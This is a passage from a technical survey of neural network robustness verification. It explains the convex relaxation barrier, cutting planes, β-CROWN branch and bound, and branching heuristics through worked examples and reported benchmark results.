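Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, asked how much verifiers could gain from better layer-by-layer convex relaxations. Their framework covers every method that encloses each nonlinear layer between a convex function below and a concave function above, given a separate range for each neuron's input. These methods include CROWN, Fast-Lin, DeepPoly and the later α-CROWN. For a ReLU, the tightest such enclosure is the triangle.

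Applying duality to the original network, without relaxing it first, gives the same value as the best layer-wise relaxation, provided that the outputs of each nonlinear layer depend on separate sets of inputs. Functions applied to one neuron at a time, such as ReLU and sigmoid, meet this condition, as does max pooling with windows that do not overlap. Salman and colleagues, who proved this result, also show that the relaxed problem and its dual have the same optimal value, as long as the enclosing functions have bounded slopes. Both approaches therefore have the same limit, which they call the convex relaxation barrier.

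They computed the ceiling to find out whether it is low enough to matter. They solved one linear program for each lower and upper limit of every hidden neuron and then one for each margin, which took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. On handwritten digits, they measured robust error, the percentage of test images that the network would misclassify under some permitted change. A verifier can only bound this from above, by counting the images it fails to certify. The results below are for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The exact solver had an hour per problem, and a range means it ran out of time on some problems.

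| Training method and size of change | Exact solver | Best layer-wise relaxation | Slopes fixed by a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.02 | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| On adversarial examples, 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On the relaxation's own bounds, 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

In the second row, at least 27 per cent of the images are robust even though no layer-wise relaxation can certify them. Better slopes and bounds close only part of this gap. For the network in the third row, the barrier hardly matters because training favoured weights for which the relaxation is accurate. Salman and colleagues accept that the barrier need not be a problem for someone who can choose how to train the network, though that option isn't available to someone who has to verify an existing network.

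A second experiment compared the largest change each method could certify with the smallest change an attack found that fooled the network. The two differed by a factor of 1.5 to 5 for digit classifiers trained normally or on adversarial examples, and by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. These figures come from ten images per dataset, and they may overstate how loose the bounds are because the attack may have missed smaller changes. Unlike the theorems, which hold for networks of any size, the gaps were measured only on these networks.

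### Why tuning the hidden limits does not break the barrier

α-CROWN can beat a linear program whose hidden limits are fixed. To see how, feed the example network into a fourth neuron with input z₄ = 0.25 − m(x), and let the new margin be 1 − ReLU(z₄). Since m is at least 0.25, z₄ is never positive and the new margin is always 1.

CROWN with every slope set to 1 bounds m between −1.75 and 2.25, and therefore z₄ between −2 and 2. The fourth neuron's upper line is then (z₄ + 2)/2. In the triangle program, m can still be as low as −0.25, which makes z₄ = 0.5. The line's value there is 1.25, so the lower bound on the new margin is −0.25 and the proof fails. Tuning the slopes of the final pass cannot improve this bound.

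Tuning the slopes behind the upper limit of z₄ as well lowers that limit from 2 to 0.5. The upper line becomes 0.2(z₄ + 2), whose height at z₄ = 0.5 is only 0.5. The bound rises to 0.5, which proves the property. A linear program cannot tune the limits in this way. They appear in the upper line as u(z − l)/(u − l), and Xu and colleagues point out that treating them as variables would make the program nonlinear. Gradient ascent requires only the derivative of the bound with respect to the slopes, including those that determine the limits.

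This does not contradict Salman and colleagues, because their ceiling already uses a linear program for every hidden limit. A backward pass can at best match the linear program for the same neuron, and a narrower range produces a triangle that lies inside the old one. By induction from the first layer, no choice of slopes can give tighter limits than those programs, or a tighter final bound. In the example, the program for z₄ also gives an upper limit of 0.5, so the ceiling for the new margin is 0.5, below the true value of 1. Joint optimisation can approach the ceiling without solving two linear programs per hidden neuron. To limit the number of slopes, Wang and colleagues let hidden neurons in the same layer share them, which loses some of the gain.

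### Looking at a neuron's inputs separately

Salman and colleagues' theorems assume that the relaxation treats the ReLU on its own, as a function of the single number z. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) instead relax the ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, using the range of each input to that sum.

Take the first neuron of the example, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). Its triangle has the upper side y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2. At the corner (1, −1) of the square, where the true output is 0, this allows y to be as high as 1. The triangle depends only on the sum, and a sum of 0 lies halfway between −2, where the output is 0, and 2, where it is 2. But the corner (1, −1) does not lie between any other points of the square, so a relaxation over both inputs can be exact there. The tightest one has two upper inequalities:

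y ≤ x₁ + 1,  y ≤ x₂ + 1.

The second inequality gives y ≤ 0 at that corner. The average of the two inequalities is the old upper bound, so together they are at least as tight everywhere. The gap between the old bound and the new ones can grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

The number of inequalities can grow rapidly with the number of inputs, and a neuron with 20 inputs may need up to 1.8 million. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues avoid listing them all by using an algorithm that checks whether a given point violates any inequality and, if so, finds one. Its running time is proportional to the number of inputs. Their fast method, FastC2V, uses a backward pass to find a worst-case input, runs that input forwards through the relaxed network to get a complete point, replaces the upper bounds that the point violates, and repeats. On their test networks, FastC2V did better than the triangle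 program applied to every neuron, so it passed the barrier while still relaxing one neuron at a time.

The tightened relaxation would not improve the bound on the original example, though. Only the third neuron there needs an upper line, and it has a single input, so its tightened relaxation is the same as the triangle.

### Constraints that join several neurons

What the example needs is a link between neurons. At (0, 0) the linear program sets y₃ to 1/2 while y₁ and y₂ are 0. The real network cannot do this, because the first two outputs always add up to at least twice the third:

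y₁ + y₂ ≥ 2y₃.

This one constraint on three neurons closes the whole gap, because it makes the margin 0.25 + y₁ + y₂ − y₃ at least 0.25 + y₃, and hence at least 0.25.

Multi-neuron relaxation uses constraints of this kind, which are linear inequalities over the inputs and outputs of several neurons. Finding them for every group of neurons in a network takes a lot of computation, so Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them only for a small selection and keep tunable single-neuron lines for the rest. They choose the neurons with rules that other verifiers use to decide which neuron to split. These rules already identify neurons whose relaxation is too loose, and a joint constraint may tighten the bound without a split. The resulting bounds are never looser than the single-neuron bounds the method starts from.

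Shmuel and Katz added the method to the verifier Marabou, which then solved 49 per cent more queries on fully connected digit classifiers and took 17 per cent less time. The baseline was Marabou without the method, so the figures do not show how the method would compare with α,β-CROWN.

### Cutting planes in the backward pass

Multi-neuron constraints usually involve neurons in only one layer. Mixed-integer solvers use a broader class called cutting planes, or cuts, which are inequalities that remove points the relaxation allows but keep every point the real problem allows. A cut can involve neurons in any layer. It can also include each neuron's state variable s, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. The relaxation lets s take any value between 0 and 1. In the example, the third neuron has s₃ = 1/2 at the linear program's optimum.

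Handing cuts to a linear programming solver would sacrifice the speed of bound propagation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, introduced GCP-CROWN, which handles them inside the backward pass. Each cut gets a multiplier μ that may take any non-negative value. In the example, 2y₃ − y₁ − y₂ is never positive for the real network, so adding μ times this quantity to the margin can only lower it:

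m ≥ 0.25 + (1 − μ)y₁ + (1 − μ)y₂ + (2μ − 1)y₃.

At μ = 1/2 the coefficient of y₃ is zero, so the bound no longer uses the third neuron's loose upper line. The other two coefficients are positive, and lower lines with slope 0 give a bound of 0.25, the true minimum. As μ rises from 0 to 1/2, the best bound rises steadily from −0.25 to 0.25, so gradient ascent can tune μ along with the slopes. In a deeper network, the verifier adds the cut's coefficients, multiplied by μ, at each layer the cut involves during the backward pass. As with the slopes, a poor choice of μ weakens the bound but leaves it valid.

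GCP-CROWN finds cuts by running an off-the-shelf mixed-integer solver on the CPU, with the solver's own branching switched off, while bound propagation and branching continue on the GPU. The verifier uses new cuts as they arrive and continues without them if none do. A slow solver therefore doesn't delay the rest of the search, but on a large network it may not produce any cuts before the time limit.

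Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, get their cuts from the branching itself. Their method, BICCOS, starts from subproblems that the verifier has already proved. Suppose it has proved the property for all inputs that leave neurons 1 and 3 inactive. It can then add

s₁ + s₃ ≥ 1

to every other subproblem, including those where it has not yet split either neuron. Unlike an ordinary cut, this one may remove inputs that really exist. That is harmless, since the verifier has already shown that none of them violates the property. The bound it computes afterwards applies only to the remaining inputs.

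A cut of this type may not improve the bound at first. In the example, the third neuron cannot be active when the first two are inactive (apart from boundary cases), which gives s₃ ≤ s₁ + s₂. The linear program's old optimum still satisfies this with s₁ = s₂ = 1/4, so the bound stays at −0.25. Once a branch makes the first two neurons inactive, the cut takes effect by forcing s₃ to 0. Cuts that involve many neurons are especially weak, because a cut that fixes ten states excludes only one combination in 1,024, compared with one in four for a cut on two neurons. Zhou and colleagues therefore score the neurons in a proved subproblem by their influence and try to drop those that the proof did not need. BICCOS also explores many shallow search trees before the main search to collect useful cuts.

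### Round input regions

All the regions so far have been boxes, in which each input varies independently. Some robustness properties instead allow any change whose Euclidean length is at most ε, so the region is a ball. Relaxing each neuron over its own range can then be very loose, because the inputs cannot all reach their extremes at once.

If a margin subtracts ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 inputs, and x lies in a ball of radius ε around zero, the true minimum is −10ε but linear relaxation gives a bound of −55ε. Each input ranges from −ε to ε, so the upper line for each ReLU is (xᵢ + ε)/2. The 100 constants lower the bound by 50ε, and minimising the linear part exactly over the ball lowers it by another 5ε. The squares of the inputs add up to at most ε², and so do the squares of the outputs, because a ReLU never increases the size of a number. This joint constraint on the outputs is enough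 to recover −10ε.

Semidefinite programming can use such facts, because it works with constraints on products of variables as well as on the variables themselves. Salman and colleagues' framework does not cover it, but they note that the layer-wise relaxation can be tighter than the semidefinite one when a layer has a single neuron. Ordinary semidefinite solvers are also far too slow for large networks. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) uses semidefinite relaxations to tighten the linear bounds while keeping the efficiency of bound propagation. It proves that the bounds can be tighter by a factor of up to √n for a one-neuron network and a ball centred on zero, where n is the number of inputs. Its experiments include models with more than 2 million parameters and 65,000 neurons. Both the theorem and the experiments concern balls, so they give little evidence about the boxes used in most policy and controller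 benchmarks.

### What a tighter bound has to save

Each of these methods needs extra computation to search for inequalities, tune multipliers or run another solver. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many subproblems the verifier has to bound. De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2024) identify computing these bounds as the main bottleneck of branch and bound, and report that off-the-shelf solvers scale poorly with network size.

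If a tighter bound takes eight times as long to compute, it saves time overall only if it reduces the number of subproblems by more than a factor of eight. If every split doubles the number of subproblems, the search has to finish more than three levels earlier. The tighter bound would waste time on an easy instance that needs only a few splits, but even a small improvement at each level could save time overall on a hard instance, where the search might otherwise go dozens of levels deep. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* argues for combining tight relaxations with branching, because tight relaxations alone are incomplete and branching with fast, loose bounds becomes less effective as networks grow.

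## How branching closes the remaining gap

α-CROWN's bound of −0.25 for the three-neuron network is too low only because the third neuron's upper line is too high at x₁ = 0. A cutting plane can correct this, but there is a simpler way. If the verifier treats inputs with x₁ ≥ 0 and inputs with x₁ ≤ 0 as two separate problems, the third neuron is linear in each of them and needs no upper line.

### The search

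Branch and bound repeats this step until nothing is left to prove. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) described several earlier exact verifiers, including Reluplex, as versions of the same search that differ in how they split, bound and order problems. With splits on neurons, the search runs as follows.

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole box. If it is positive, stop, because the property holds. Otherwise, put the box on a list of open subproblems.
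2. Take a subproblem off the list and choose an unstable neuron with input z. Make two copies of the subproblem, one with the condition z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0.
3. Compute a lower bound for each copy, and discard any copy whose bound is positive.
4. For each remaining copy, run the network on a promising input, such as the one where the linear bound is lowest. If the margin there is zero or less, stop, because the property is false. Otherwise, add the copy to the list.
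5. Return to step 2. If the list is empty, the property holds. If time runs out first, the answer is unknown.

Every input in the box satisfies at least one of the two conditions in step 2, so the discarded and open subproblems together cover the whole box. At any point in the search, the lowest bound among the open subproblems is therefore a valid lower bound for the original problem, provided it is not positive. Wang and colleagues also stop the search early to use it as an incomplete verifier. A counterexample in step 4 may lie outside the subproblem that led to it, since a violation anywhere in the original box refutes the property.

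α,β-CROWN tries the steps that need less computation first. For control problems, Li and colleagues describe a pipeline that starts with a gradient-based search for a counterexample, then computes bounds without branching, and splits only if both fail. Bunel and colleagues always take the open subproblem with the lowest bound next. The order hardly matters when the property is true, because the verifier has to settle every subproblem anyway, but a good order can lead to a counterexample much sooner when the property is false.

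### Two ways to split the example

Splitting on x₁ finishes the proof at once. Where x₁ ≥ 0, the third neuron outputs exactly x₁. With a slope of 1/2 for each of the other two neurons,

m(x) ≥ 0.25 + ½(x₁ + x₂) + ½(x₁ − x₂) − x₁ = 0.25.

Where x₁ ≤ 0, the third neuron outputs 0, and slopes of 0 for the other two again give a bound of 0.25. Both bounds are positive, so the verifier needs only three bounds, one for the square and one for each half. The halves require different slopes, and neither pair matches the (1/4, 1/4) that was best for the whole square, so the verifier tunes the slopes again in each subproblem.

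Splitting on x₁ + x₂, the first neuron's input, goes much worse. Where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs x₁ + x₂, but the third still needs its upper line:

m(x) ≥ 0.25 + (x₁ + x₂) + α₂(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + 1)/2
 = −0.25 + (0.5 + α₂)x₁ + (1 − α₂)x₂.

Neither coefficient can be negative, so the minimum over the square is at (−1, −1). This minimum is −1.75 for every α₂, 1.5 lower than the bound before the split. But (−1, −1) is outside this branch, because x₁ + x₂ is −2 there. The calculation used the condition x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 to replace the ReLU but did not enforce it when minimizing over the square.

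### Putting the split into the bound

β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, keeps the condition without giving up the closed-form minimum over a box. Suppose f is a linear lower bound on the margin and the branch requires z ≥ 0, where z is linear in the inputs. For any β ≥ 0, the product βz is non-negative throughout the branch, so subtracting it can only lower f there. Hence

min over the branch of f ≥ min over the branch of (f − βz) ≥ min over the box of (f − βz).

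The second inequality holds because the box contains the whole branch. The last expression no longer has a condition attached, so the verifier can minimise it coordinate by coordinate as before. If the branch requires z ≤ 0, the verifier adds βz instead. The number β is a Lagrange multiplier, and the best bound of this kind is

max over β ≥ 0 of min over x in the box of (f(x) − βz(x)).

In a deeper network, z may belong to a hidden neuron and depend on x in a nonlinear way. β-CROWN therefore applies the multiplier during the backward pass, at the layer that contains the split neuron. Suppose the pass has reached outputs with coefficients aⱼ. For a split neuron, the coefficient on the input zⱼ becomes

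aⱼ − βⱼ  if the branch requires zⱼ ≥ 0,

βⱼ  if the branch requires zⱼ ≤ 0.

Without the multiplier, these would be aⱼ and 0, the usual coefficients for active and inactive neurons. The pass then substitutes z = Wh + b and carries on to the previous layer. Wang and colleagues write the whole step as

A_previous = (AD + βᵀS)W,

where A holds the coefficients on the layer's outputs, D is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of the chosen lines, and S is a diagonal matrix with −1 for each neuron the branch makes active, +1 for each it makes inactive and 0 for the rest. At every layer, the new expression is no larger than the old one anywhere in the branch, so the linear function at the end is a valid lower bound there.

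Each split neuron requires one extra addition, and the computation grows with network size at the same rate as CROWN's. The verifier tunes the multipliers and the slopes together by gradient ascent, resetting any negative β to 0. It does not have to find the best values for either.

In the branch x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 of the example, the multiplier changes the bound to

m(x) ≥ −0.25 + (0.5 + α₂ − β)x₁ + (1 − α₂ − β)x₂.

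Both coefficients vanish when β = 3/4 and α₂ = 1/4, which raises the bound from −1.75 to −0.25. In the other branch the first neuron outputs 0, and

m(x) ≥ −0.25 + (α₂ − 0.5 + β)x₁ + (β − α₂)x₂.

Here β = 1/4 and α₂ = 1/4 also give −0.25. No other values give a better bound in either branch, because both branches contain the origin, where the relaxation still allows a margin of −0.25.

| Branch | Best bound with β = 0 | Best bound with β tuned |
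|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≥ 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| x₁ ≤ 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | −1.75 | −0.25 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | −0.75 | −0.25 |

In the lower two branches, the tuned multiplier leaves the first neuron's input with a coefficient of 1/4 (1 − 3/4 in one and 0 + 1/4 in the other). This is the slope α-CROWN chose for that neuron before the split. The multiplier has reversed the loosening of the bound, but the split itself has not improved the bound.

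### Why the search ends

Once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, the network is linear on each remaining subproblem, so the verifier no longer needs a relaxation. It only has to minimise a linear function under linear constraints, and by strong duality the best multipliers give the exact minimum. If that minimum is positive, the verifier discards the subproblem. Otherwise, the subproblem contains a real counterexample. Wang and colleagues use this argument to prove that branch and bound with β-CROWN is complete. The theorem assumes optimal multipliers, which a fixed number of gradient steps may not reach.

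Without multipliers, the search can run out of neurons to split before it proves the property. In the subproblem where all three neurons of the example have been split and are active, the margin is 0.25 + x₁. Plain CROWN minimises this over the whole square and gets a lower bound of −0.75, and no neuron is left to split. A multiplier of 1 on the condition x₁ ≥ 0 cancels the x₁ and raises the bound to 0.25. The earlier verifier of Xu and colleagues had no such multipliers, and according to Wang and colleagues it needed a slow linear programming solver to guarantee completeness.

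Multipliers also expose subproblems that contain no inputs at all. Suppose the network had a fourth neuron with input x₁ + 0.1, and a subproblem made that neuron inactive but the first two active. The first two conditions add up to 2x₁ ≥ 0, while the new one requires x₁ ≤ −0.1. Give the first two conditions a multiplier of t each and the new one 2t. The terms they add to the bound are

−t(x₁ + x₂) − t(x₁ − x₂) + 2t(x₁ + 0.1) = 0.2t.

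The bound therefore rises without limit as t grows. Once it is positive, the verifier discards the subproblem without needing to detect that it is empty.

The guarantee does not cover speed. With n unstable neurons, the verifier may have to bound as many as 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 subproblems, including 2ⁿ that are fully split. For 30 unstable neurons, the total is more than two billion. The order of the splits determines how many it has to bound. In the example, splitting on x₁ first takes three bounds. Splitting on x₁ + x₂, then x₁ − x₂, then x₁ takes 15 if the verifier keeps the hidden limits it started with. This order takes more because all four subproblems after the second split contain the origin, where the third neuron's upper line is still 0.5 too high.

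### Keeping the hidden limits fixed

New limits would have helped in two of those four subproblems. If x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both non-negative, then so is x₁, and the third neuron is stable without being split. If both are non-positive, then so is x₁, and the neuron is again stable. In general, splitting one neuron can tighten the limits of every neuron in later layers.

Verifiers usually forgo the gain from updating hidden neurons' limits after each split because the updates take too much computation. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, point out that updating the limits after a split in the first layer requires computing two bounds for every neuron in the later hidden layers, or thousands of bounds per subproblem for a medium-sized convolutional network. Their verifier computes the hidden limits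 once, before the first split, so it can visit more subproblems in the same time. β-CROWN could tune the hidden limits in each subproblem, but Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, report that existing implementations fix them at the start and tune only the final pass.

*Clip-and-Verify* offers a compromise that is now part of α,β-CROWN. Each split gives a linear inequality that the inputs must satisfy. For each input, the verifier sets the others to the values that make the inequality easiest to satisfy, solves for that input, and removes the impossible part of its range. It then updates the hidden neurons' limits by evaluating their stored linear bounds over the smaller box, without new backward passes. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem, whereas recomputing the limits with backward passes can take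 10 seconds.

Boxes record splits crudely, though. The condition x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 cuts a triangle off the square in the example, but each input can still take any value from −1 to 1, so the box does not shrink. Zhou and colleagues also provide a slower variant that uses multipliers to tighten the limits on individual neurons, much as β-CROWN does for the margin.

### Choosing a neuron

The best way to choose which neuron to split would be to bound both branches for every unstable neuron and pick the neuron with the best result. This strategy is known as full strong branching in integer programming. With thousands of candidates in every subproblem, it would take far longer than the search it is meant to shorten, so verifiers estimate the effect of each split instead.

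BaBSR, the heuristic of Bunel and colleagues, scores every neuron in a single backward pass. Take a neuron whose input has limits l and u and whose constant term is b, let a be the coefficient on its output, and write s = u/(u − l). BaBSR assumes that both of the neuron's lines have slope s, so before the split the constant b contributes s·a·b to the bound. After the split it contributes 0 if the neuron is inactive and a·b if it is active. In both cases the offset of the upper line disappears. The estimated changes in the bound are therefore

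−s·a·b + g  in the inactive branch,

(1 − s)·a·b + g  in the active branch,

where g = |a|·(−ul)/(u − l) if a is negative, and g = 0 otherwise. The score is the absolute value of the smaller change, and the verifier splits the neuron with the highest score.

The term g is how much the upper line's intercept lowers the bound. No neuron in the example has a constant term, so each score is just g. The third neuron has a coefficient of −1 and limits of −1 and 1, so g = 0.5. The other two have positive coefficients and score 0. BaBSR therefore splits on x₁, which finishes the proof.

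The estimate leaves out how a split changes the coefficients in earlier layers. Bunel and colleagues justify this by observing that the terms it keeps generally dominate when the weights within each layer are of similar size. They also found two cases where the scores were unreliable. Splits in a very sparse convolutional layer often did little to improve the bound, and scores that were all close to zero gave no useful ranking. De Palma and colleagues describe a fallback for the second case that ranks the neurons by g alone.

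Their own heuristic, filtered smart branching (FSB), uses scores of this kind only to draw up a shortlist. From each layer it takes the neuron with the highest value of a modified BaBSR score and the neuron with the highest g. It then computes quick bounds L₋ and L₊ for the two branches of each candidate, and splits the candidate with the largest

min(L₋, L₊).

The minimum is used because the verifier has to prove both branches, and a split that helps only one leaves the other as hard as before. A network with six hidden layers has at most 12 candidates and needs at most 24 quick bounds, however wide the layers are.

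For the quick bounds, De Palma and colleagues take the better of CROWN and a method with the same slopes as Fast-Lin. In the example, x₁ is a candidate under both criteria, and its worse branch gets a quick bound of −0.75. The worse branch of x₁ + x₂ would get −1.75. Both are far below the tuned bounds of 0.25 and −0.25, because the quick methods tune neither slopes nor multipliers, but they rank the two splits correctly.

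*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls FSB the state-of-the-art heuristic in α,β-CROWN and treats it as a search that looks one split ahead. It proposes looking two splits ahead near the top of the tree, where a bad choice makes the verifier repeat work in every branch below it. Its scores also favour splits that are balanced between the two branches. In the version for the verifier Marabou, a split that stabilises p neurons in one branch and q in the other scores pq/(p + q + 1), so stabilising five in each branch scores about 2.3, while stabilising nine in one and one in the other scores about 0.8.

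Another objection to scores like BaBSR's is that they describe a neuron over its whole range, whereas the proof may be failing at one particular input. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, take the input where the linear bound is lowest and look for neurons with a large relaxation error there. In their illustration, one neuron has limits −2 and 18 and another has −4 and 4. At the failing input their values are 8 and 0, so the upper lines are too high by 1 and 2 respectively. A rule that splits the neuron with the widest range would choose the first, although the second contributes more to the failure. The illustration is weaker evidence against BaBSR, whose intercept term is also larger for the second neuron (2, compared with 1.8 for the first, if the coefficients are of equal size).

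### Splitting the inputs instead

A verifier can also cut the input box itself, usually by halving the range of one input. The simplest rule is to halve the longest side. Li and colleagues (of the control tutorial) describe a second rule, which uses the linear bound a·x + d that the verifier has just computed and halves the input with the largest

|aᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ).

If the linear function stayed the same, halving the range of input i would raise the function's minimum by half this amount in one of the two boxes and leave it unchanged in the other. Bunel and colleagues use a rule that needs more computation. They compute quick bounds for both halves of every input's range and split the input whose worse half has the best bound. FSB uses the same criterion but applies it only to a shortlist.

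In the example, halving the range of x₁ gives the same two subproblems as splitting the third neuron, so it also finishes the proof. The two inputs have equally long ranges, so the longest-side rule doesn't favor either. The sensitivity rule favors x₁ if the slopes are (1, 1), because the linear bound is then −0.25 + 1.5x₁ and the scores are 3 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. But after α-CROWN tunes the slopes to (1/4, 1/4), which gives the best bound, the linear bound is the constant −0.25 and both scores are 0, so the sensitivity rule no longer favors either input. Li and colleagues note that the sensitivity rule usually beats halving the longest side, but not always.

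Splitting the input box tightens the bounds on all hidden neurons at once, including those in the first layer. The subproblems are still boxes, so they need no multipliers and can never be empty. The method works for any function with linear bounds that tighten as the box shrinks, whether or not it contains ReLUs. If the true minimum of the margin is positive, sufficiently small boxes will all have positive bounds, although there is no fixed limit on how many the verifier needs.

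Input splitting is practical for networks with few inputs, such as controllers that observe a handful of state variables. Halving every input once produces 32 boxes for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, but 2⁷⁸⁴ for a 28-by-28-pixel image. Neuron splits suit image classifiers better, because halving the range of a single pixel barely changes the problem, while splitting a well-chosen hidden neuron can remove an error that depends on hundreds of pixels together. Bunel and colleagues found input splits inadequate for large networks, partly because the inputs are only a small share of the possible places to split.

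Smooth nonlinearities make neuron splits harder, because no split makes them linear. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GenBaB, which cuts a neuron's range [l, u] at a chosen point p and relaxes each part separately. It picks the p that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines over [l, p] and [p, u]. For x² over a range of width w, with a chord above and a tangent at the midpoint below, the area is w³/4. The best cut is in the middle and reduces the area to w³/16. Further cuts shrink it more, but never to zero. For sine and other functions the best point is often elsewhere, so GenBaB computes it in advance for a grid of possible values of l and u and stores the results in a table. Building the table took between 49 seconds and about 13 minutes per model, and the same table works for every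 instance. To choose which neuron to split, GenBaB estimates each branch's bound from linear bounds stored during the first pass. It carries these to the input, whereas BaBSR discards the linear terms early. Wang and colleagues caution that completeness is difficult to guarantee for such functions.

### What determines the running time

With bounding as the bottleneck, the running time depends mainly on three quantities. If the verifier bounds N subproblems in total, bounding one takes time t, and a GPU can bound B of them together in about the same time as one, then the running time is roughly

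T ≈ N × t / B.

Better heuristics reduce N, parallel hardware raises B, and tighter bounds trade a smaller N for a larger t.

In tests by Wang and colleagues on a small image classifier, β-CROWN processed about 500 times as many branches as a linear programming solver in about a tenth of the time. BaBSR chose the splits in both cases. The solver-based verifier averaged 2,368 seconds and 1,021 branches per property, while β-CROWN averaged 226 seconds and about 510,000 branches. The comparison is a little rough because the solver-based verifier reached the one-hour limit on 36 per cent of the properties, against 6 per cent for β-CROWN, and these unfinished searches lower its branch count.

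Batch size depends on the network and the GPU's memory. De Palma and colleagues used batches of 100 to 1,600 subproblems on image classifiers, far fewer than the tens of thousands that α,β-CROWN can run at once on control problems. A larger network increases t and reduces B, and it may also increase N if more of its neurons are unstable. An easy instance gains little from a large B, because a search only five splits deep has at most 32 subproblems, which leaves most of the GPU idle.

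The best balance between t and N can also change during a search. The first gradient steps usually improve a bound the most, but splits also tend to improve it less as the search goes deeper. De Palma and colleagues therefore start with few steps per subproblem and track how much recent splits have raised the bound. The verifier switches to more steps per subproblem when they are expected to raise the bound more than splitting would in the same time.

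Faster bounding alone does not let the verifier search much deeper. A GPU that bounds 1,000 subproblems in a tenth of a second can bound 3 million in five minutes, enough to complete a tree 20 splits deep. A GPU ten times as fast would bound 30 million and complete a tree 23 splits deep. Both are a tiny part of the full tree for a network with 1,000 unstable neurons, so the verifier can succeed only if most bounds become positive after a few splits.

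## Experiments that change one component at a time

A verifier's speed depends on its bounding method, its branching heuristic and the machine it runs on. A new verifier often differs from an old one in all three, so the most informative experiments change one and keep the others fixed. Many of these experiments use the same three image classifiers, which makes their results fairly easy to compare.

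### Replacing the linear programming solver

Most branch-and-bound verifiers before α-CROWN bounded each subproblem with a linear programming solver. Xu and colleagues replaced the solver with α-CROWN and kept BaBSR as the rule for choosing which neuron to split. They tested both versions on three convolutional networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs: Base (3,172 ReLUs), Wide (6,244) and Deep (3,756). To prove a property, the verifier had to show that no permitted change to a photograph gives one particular wrong label a higher score than the right one. Each verifier ran for up to an hour per property on one Intel i7-7700K core, and α-CROWN also used a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card.

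The properties for Base fall into three groups by how long the linear programming verifier took: under 800 seconds (easy), up to 2,400 seconds (medium) or longer (hard). α-CROWN cut the average time from 522 to 12 seconds on the easy group and from 1,335 to 42 seconds on the medium one. On the hard group, the share of properties that timed out fell from 35 to 13 per cent. The share fell from 50 to 8.5 per cent on Wide and from 54 to 1.6 per cent on Deep. The average times for these sets probably understate the gain, because a property that times out counts as 3,600 seconds however long it would have taken.

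Both verifiers finished every property in the easy group, so their results there show where the speedup comes from. The linear programming verifier bounded 585 subproblems on average and took about 0.9 seconds for each. α-CROWN bounded 2,589, about four times as many, partly because this version, unlike a linear program, did not enforce the split conditions. But it took less than 5 milliseconds for each, which made it almost 200 times faster per subproblem.

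### How much of the gain comes from the GPU

α-CROWN ran on a GPU and the linear programming solver did not, so the comparison mixes a better algorithm with better hardware. To separate them, Xu and colleagues removed slope optimisation and batching in turn. Batches held up to 400 subproblems. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Bounding method | Base, easy | Base, medium | Base, hard | Wide | Deep |
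|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 522 | 1,335 | 2,875 | 3,326 | 2,855 |
| Fixed slopes, in batches | 587 | 1,470 | 3,014 | 3,457 | 2,999 |
| Tuned slopes, one subproblem at a time | 94 | 362 | 1,384 | 737 | 287 |
| Tuned slopes, in batches | 12 | 42 | 634 | 375 | 82 |

With fixed slopes, a GPU running in batches was slower than a linear programming solver on one CPU core, because the bounds were so loose that splitting hardly improved them. The verifier also passes its subproblems to a linear programming solver once 12,000 of them are open, which probably explains why the first two rows are so similar. Tuning the slopes made the verifier two to ten times as fast as linear programming even without batches, and adding batches multiplied that speed by a further two to nine. The GPU's parallelism therefore helped only once the bounds were tight enough to settle subproblems.

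The version that bounded one subproblem at a time still used the GPU, so Xu and colleagues also ran the full method on CPUs alone. On a single core, it was still much faster than the linear programming verifier with BaBSR and competitive with a linear programming verifier that used a GPU to choose its splits. More cores helped, but eight cores were still far slower than one core with a GPU, especially on the Wide and Deep networks.

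The choice of implementation seems to matter much less for the tightness of the bounds, as LeCates and Wu showed by comparing Luna with auto_LiRPA.

### Enforcing the splits

Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on 100 properties for each of the same three networks, again with a one-hour limit. Each cell below gives the average time, the average number of subproblems and the share of properties that timed out.

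| Bounding method and branching rule | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, BaBSR | 2,368 s; 1,021; 36% | 2,871 s; 813; 49% | 2,751 s; 401; 39% |
| Linear programming, learned rule | 1,795 s; 565; 33% | 1,367 s; 373; 15% | 1,055 s; 132; 4% |
| Lagrangian decomposition, BaBSR | 808 s; 195,480; 20% | 506 s; 74,203; 10% | 266 s; 12,723; 4% |
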